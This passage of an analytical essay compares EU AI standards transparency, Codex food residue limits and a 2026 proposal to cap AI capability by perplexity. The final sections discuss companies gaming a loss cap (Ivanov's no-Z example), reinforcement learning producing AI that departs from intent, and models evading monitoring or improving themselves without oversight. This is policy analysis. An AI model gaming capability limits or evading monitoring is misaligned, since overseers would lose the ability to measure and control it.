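Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. Much of the case concerned the meaning of "transparency", which both sides said they supported. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission had called transparency a key principle of standards work. CEN and CENELEC pointed to JTC 21's website, a newsletter with about 500 subscribers and the public enquiry on every draft. For the campaigners, transparency meant knowing who had argued for which wording and who paid them. The standards bodies could be fully transparent in their own sense without disclosing any of this.

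The Commission also argued on legal grounds that the court's ruling on access doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It added that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. Anjinho replied, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting stage, and asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

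If the Commission is right about the law, citizens can read a threshold once it binds them, but not the arguments about where to set it. They can comment on a draft during the enquiry, but they won't know which alternatives the committee rejected.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law, and she made suggestions for encouraging the standards bodies to be more open. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission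 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) opened with the request for more transparency.

The decision is a success for the Commission, because an independent official inspected internal documents and concluded that the reviews were meaningful. But it doesn't resolve the Ada Lovelace Institute's concern. An Ombudsman looks for bad administration, and the Commission can follow every rule and still leave a value judgment to people with no mandate to make it. The Ombudsman's suggestions also aren't binding. EN 18286 had already been applicable for six weeks when the decision came, so more openness can help only with later standards and revisions.

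The Commission could act on them through the new law on standards it proposed in October 2026. The proposal would repeal the regulation that now governs the standards bodies (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) emphasises faster work and more representation for smaller companies. Neither aim would necessarily give a benefit claimant more of a say, and faster work might well make it harder for a charity with one part-time expert to keep up.

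### Narrower standards, or more disclosure?

JTC 21's main drafts have to serve every high-risk use, from exam marking to asylum claims, which helps explain why they contain no thresholds. One remedy is to write standards for single uses. A standard for software that selects benefit claims could require that no group's false positive rate be more than 1.25 times another's. The city's adjusted software would fail, because its false positive rates are 7.5 and 5.6 per cent, a ratio of about 1.35, even though it passes at 1.25 on the equality office's metric. The firm would know the limit before it started work, and the claimants' association could object to a specific number instead of a vague adjective.

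Writing a separate standard for each use would bring the argument into the open, which is a large advantage, but it would take a long time. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, most of them with several kinds of system, and JTC 21 has already struggled to produce one set of general standards. A committee on recruitment software might attract mainly vendors. Narrow standards also require value judgments as much as broad ones do, so who sits on each committee would matter more.

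The EU could instead have public authorities choose the threshold and engineers work out how to measure it. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Commissioners aren't directly elected, and the history of NICE's threshold shows that politicians may act on reasons that have little to do with the people affected. Still, Parliament can publicly question a commissioner about a threshold, which it can't easily do with an anonymous expert.

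Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose the other remedy in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They describe three options for standards bodies. The first is to answer the hard questions of value themselves, although they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. The second is to look for an existing consensus and write it down. One major standards organisation has usually done this, according to the paper's study of its history. Laux and his colleagues think this gives a false sense of safety, because the consensus may be wrong or too limited, and developers or users then have to decide what fairness requires.

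They prefer a third course, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify the minimum tests a provider must run, what it must document and what it must report publicly, so that people closer to each use can make informed ethical decisions. In the invented city, the firm would have to publish each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and share of flags that were correct, including any figures that made it look bad. The council could then choose a limit in a public meeting. This is the fourth clause in the table, and it comes closest to meeting both of the Commission's demands.

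The proposal works best where the local decision-maker answers to the people affected, as a city council partly does. It works less well for Marta, because the decision-maker in her case is the bank. The bank already knows more about its software than she does, and publishing the error rates wouldn't give her a say in them, though she might choose another bank if one would lend to her.

New York's law on hiring software is the closest thing to a trial of a disclosure standard, and the results are discouraging because few employers published an audit. The AI Act gives developers less room to avoid publishing, because it classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, though providers can claim exceptions. Such a standard would need inspectors to check that the reports exist and the calculations are right.

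JTC 21 would still have to pick the metrics. It could make that choice matter less by requiring several that are known to conflict, but the reports would then be longer and fewer people would read them.

Disclosure would also leave a legal gap, because Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be acceptable, not that providers publish their risks. A firm could accurately report error rates that are unacceptably high. The European Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC suggests a way round this, since it limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements covered by a cited standard, or by the cited part of one. The Commission could therefore cite a standard for its tests and reports but not for acceptability. A provider would then get the presumption for having measured its errors properly, but would have to defend its limit of 15 per cent itself if an authority challenged it.

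## What happens when a number stands in for a dispute?

Food standards carry an older version of the presumption that European firms get from following a cited standard. Two UN agencies founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write international food standards. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that took effect in 1995, a government whose rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. A government that sets stricter rules needs a scientific justification. In 1995 and again in 2012, Codex members ended a long argument about meat by narrowly voting for a standard, and the members who lost have had years to respond.

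In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar approach to a much newer argument. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and have suggested a way to measure the gap.

### How much ractopamine is safe to eat?

A maximum residue limit is the highest concentration of a drug that a food may contain. The 2012 vote was about limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* lists them as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

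A joint expert committee of the two UN agencies had worked them out from a safe daily dose, which it based on a study of six healthy men. It judged that 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight had no effect on the heart. It divided this by 50, to allow for differences between people and for the small number of volunteers, and rounded the result down to 1. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore eat 60 micrograms a day. Someone who ate 300 grams of meat, 100 of liver and 50 of kidney every day, all at the Codex limits, would take in 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5 micrograms. (The committee's own calculation also counted the drug's breakdown products and still came out below the safe dose.)

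The EU's food safety authority examined the same study in 2009 and found it too weak to establish a safe dose. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about inductive risk, because someone has to decide how cautious to be about a study of six men. If the committee had divided by 500, the 60-kilogram person could have eaten only about 8 micrograms a day, and the diet above would have exceeded that.

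Research could answer some of the other objections. People in China eat more offal, including lungs, for which there was no limit. So in 2010 the committee looked at Chinese data on residues in those organs and kept its recommendations.

But many opponents would have objected to ractopamine even if they had thought the meat harmless. Some studies have found that treated pigs are harder to handle and more easily stressed. Some people dislike giving healthy animals drugs to make them more profitable, or fear that the practice favours large farms over small ones. Others want to be able to avoid such meat, and a label might satisfy them. A residue limit doesn't address any of this, and Codex doesn't decide whether farmers may use a drug.

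### Two narrow votes

The earlier argument was about growth hormones in beef cattle. The European Community banned them in the 1980s and stopped importing beef from treated cattle in 1989. In 1991, Codex members voted against setting standards for the hormones. In July 1995 they voted again, by secret ballot, and adopted the standards by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. They set limits for two synthetic hormones and decided that three natural ones didn't need any. The WTO agreement had taken effect six months earlier, so this time the result had legal consequences.

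At the same meeting, Codex adopted a statement on what to do when members agree about health protection but differ over "other considerations". Members who object may decline to accept a standard without necessarily stopping the others from adopting it. This rule is sensible when members agree about toxicology and disagree only about the other considerations, but it is less useful when they disagree about both.

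An attempt to adopt the ractopamine limits failed in 2011. Officials from USTR and the US agriculture department said in a joint statement that "political considerations should not cloud" the decisions of a food safety authority. A year later the limits passed 69 to 67, with seven abstentions. The vote would have been a tie if one supporter had changed sides. Global Farmer Network's *Ractopamine maximum residue standards approved by Codex* points out that about 50 members didn't vote at all.

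USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) lists the vote on ractopamine limits among actions that "affirmed the importance of science". EU ministers, whose conclusions appear in 3tres3 (2012), regretted that Codex had adopted a standard by two votes rather than by consensus. The ministers had the better argument about what a vote can show, because the case that the residues were safe rested on the expert committee's work and would have been just as strong if the vote had gone the other way. Members also had money at stake. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* calls the result a big win for the trade interests of the United States, Brazil and Canada.

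### What the losers did

The United States and Canada challenged the European hormone ban at the WTO. The first panel of judges treated the Codex standards as close to decisive and ruled that Europe had broken its obligations by not basing its rules on them. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning and held that a country may choose a higher level of protection than Codex does. But Europe still lost, because any such rule must rest on a risk assessment. The European studies dealt with the dangers of hormones in general and hadn't assessed the risk from residues in meat.

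Europe kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, including Roquefort cheese and truffles. Europe commissioned more research and made its ban on one of the hormones, oestradiol, permanent in 2003. A second round of litigation ended inconclusively in 2008. The following year the two sides agreed on a quota for beef from cattle never given the hormones, and the United States dropped its tariffs in 2011. Under a later agreement, the American share of the quota was due to reach 35,000 tonnes in 2026.

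The EU reacted to the ractopamine vote in the same way. A Commission spokesman said the EU banned imports from countries using the drug and intended "to continue to do so", according to eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012). China, Russia and India also opposed the drug, the article adds. Agri-Pulse's *Codex approves prescribed ractopamine levels in beef and pork* (2012) predicted that the limits would make it easier to challenge such bans at the WTO, and Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, predicted "another endless transatlantic trade dispute". The dispute has been long but fairly quiet, because nobody brought the WTO case. Instead, some big American meat companies stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine so that they could sell to China.

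Both bans were still in place when the EU and the United States announced a trade framework in August 2025. The framework would simplify certificates for pork and dairy products, but it didn't open the European market to hormone-treated beef. Britain, which kept the hormone ban after leaving the EU, agreed in May 2025 to a quota of 13,000 tonnes of hormone-free American beef. A government that wanted to settle the issue through litigation in 2026 would also have had trouble doing so, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since the end of 2019.

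### Was the limit any use?

Defenders of the votes can say that traders and judges need a common reference, even if governments will never share the values behind it. This argument is strong for traders, because without an agreed limit, a country that insists on "zero" residue makes the threshold depend on what its laboratories can detect. If one laboratory can detect 1 microgram per kilogram and another 0.1, a shipment with 0.5 passes at the first and fails at the second. An exporter can plan for a fixed limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram.

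Taiwan is the defenders' best case. Its opposition parties wanted to wait for Codex before deciding whether to relax a ban on beef with ractopamine residue. Shih (2012), in *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports*, reports that after Codex voted, a government spokesman asked them to use its standard as a reference. Parliament allowed the beef that month. Taiwan opened its market to pork with residues in 2021, though its own farmers still couldn't use the drug. Voters narrowly rejected a renewed import ban in a referendum. China, too, promised in its 2020 trade deal with the United States to apply Codex limits to hormones in imported beef.

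The Codex limits mattered less to the judges. The Appellate Body asked whether Europe had assessed the risk from residues, and it could have asked that even if Codex had never voted. The limits also didn't do much to end the transatlantic dispute. The beef quotas and the ractopamine-free pork worked because the two sides stopped arguing over how much residue was safe and traded meat from untreated animals.

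The limits also left the disagreement in the open, since the EU announced at once that it would not change its policy. But they affected which reasons counted. A government defending a stricter food safety rule at the WTO has to argue about risk to health, even if its citizens care more about the pigs. It can also try to defend the rule on moral grounds, since the Appellate Body accepted in a 2014 case about seal products that concern for animal welfare could justify a trade restriction in this way, but that is a separate legal argument with its own conditions.

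### A yardstick for superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose keeping people in charge by limiting, relative to human ability, the capability of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

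A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose that the next three words are ones to which it had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity on those words is

$\left(\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{8}\right)^{-1/3} = 64^{1/3} = 4$

On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge quantity of text.

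OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for loss as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Loss has also held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Pachocki published the scores of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 per cent a year to about 14 per cent.

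### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

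Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. It covers 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. At those rates, a gain of 20 points takes about a year and a half without a cap and almost three years with one. So a cap might at most halve the speed of progress, which some people would consider a success. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' own models, and those companies would have a strong incentive to put more effort into the later stage of training if someone capped the first.

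Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss gets worse but its abilities don't. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. A regulator would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

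The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious objection because it means a company could keep to the limit in good faith and still make matters worse.

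The units are also a problem. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that models cut text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats "unfair" as a single piece and assigns it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into "un" and "fair" and assigns each 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has a perplexity of 4. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did. Until the companies do so on a shared text, outsiders can't tell which company a given limit would stop first.

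### If the yardstick were perfect

A perfect measure of capability would remove most of Kaplan's objections, but it would not settle a disagreement about the goal. Imagining such a measure therefore helps show what the two companies would still argue about.

Kaplan, Altman and Brockman might disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, without human oversight. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But these goals aren't identical. If a company's AI far surpassed people while its staff understood and approved each step of its development, that seems compatible with Kaplan's aim, but Altman and Brockman's limits might forbid it. Conversely, a fairly modest AI that rewrote itself overnight with nobody watching could stay under a limit on capability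 and still be what Kaplan fears. Kaplan's concern fits the measures he would track alongside loss, which are a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Perplexity also fits OpenAI's own goal less well than it seems. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but people are poor at guessing the next word. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models of the time were better at it than people. So a perplexity score can rank two models without showing how far either exceeds human ability at anything else.

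Values enter rival measures too. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They say openly that they would rather count harmless work as dangerous than miss dangerous work. A company that expects AI to cure diseases soon might prefer the opposite error, and refining the definition would not settle that disagreement.

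### Meat and models

Both measures cover only part of what people are arguing about. A laboratory can test a pork chop for ractopamine but can't tell from the meat how the pig lived, and a model's perplexity doesn't show what it learned in reinforcement learning. But a residue limit doesn't make anyone treat pigs worse, whereas a perplexity limit could shift research toward reinforcement learning, which is measured less and may be riskier.

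The Codex experts also had a dose and an effect to work from. They could dispute the margin of safety, but a microgram is the same everywhere, and they had some idea of how too high a dose would affect the heart. Nobody has comparable evidence linking a given perplexity to a danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If companies simply set the first limit a little beyond their current models, that limit would have much the same origin as NICE's first threshold, which matched decisions its committees had already made.

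The beef and AI disputes differ most in what happens when somebody rejects the agreed limit. The EU rejected the Codex limits by adopting stricter rules. It paid for that in tariffs and more expensive meat, while Americans went on eating what they liked. A company that rejected a limit on AI would exceed it, and if Altman and Brockman are right about the danger, everyone else would share the risk. Thirty years of open disagreement about beef has been expensive but tolerable. An agreement on AI might be worth very little if half the companies ignored it, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

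Such rules would need someone to enforce them, and Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't name a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. An independent laboratory could standardize the units by keeping a secret text and testing every company's models on it. Setting the limit would be harder. OpenAI says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but there is no list of who can vote on this question and no rule for counting the votes, whereas Codex had both.
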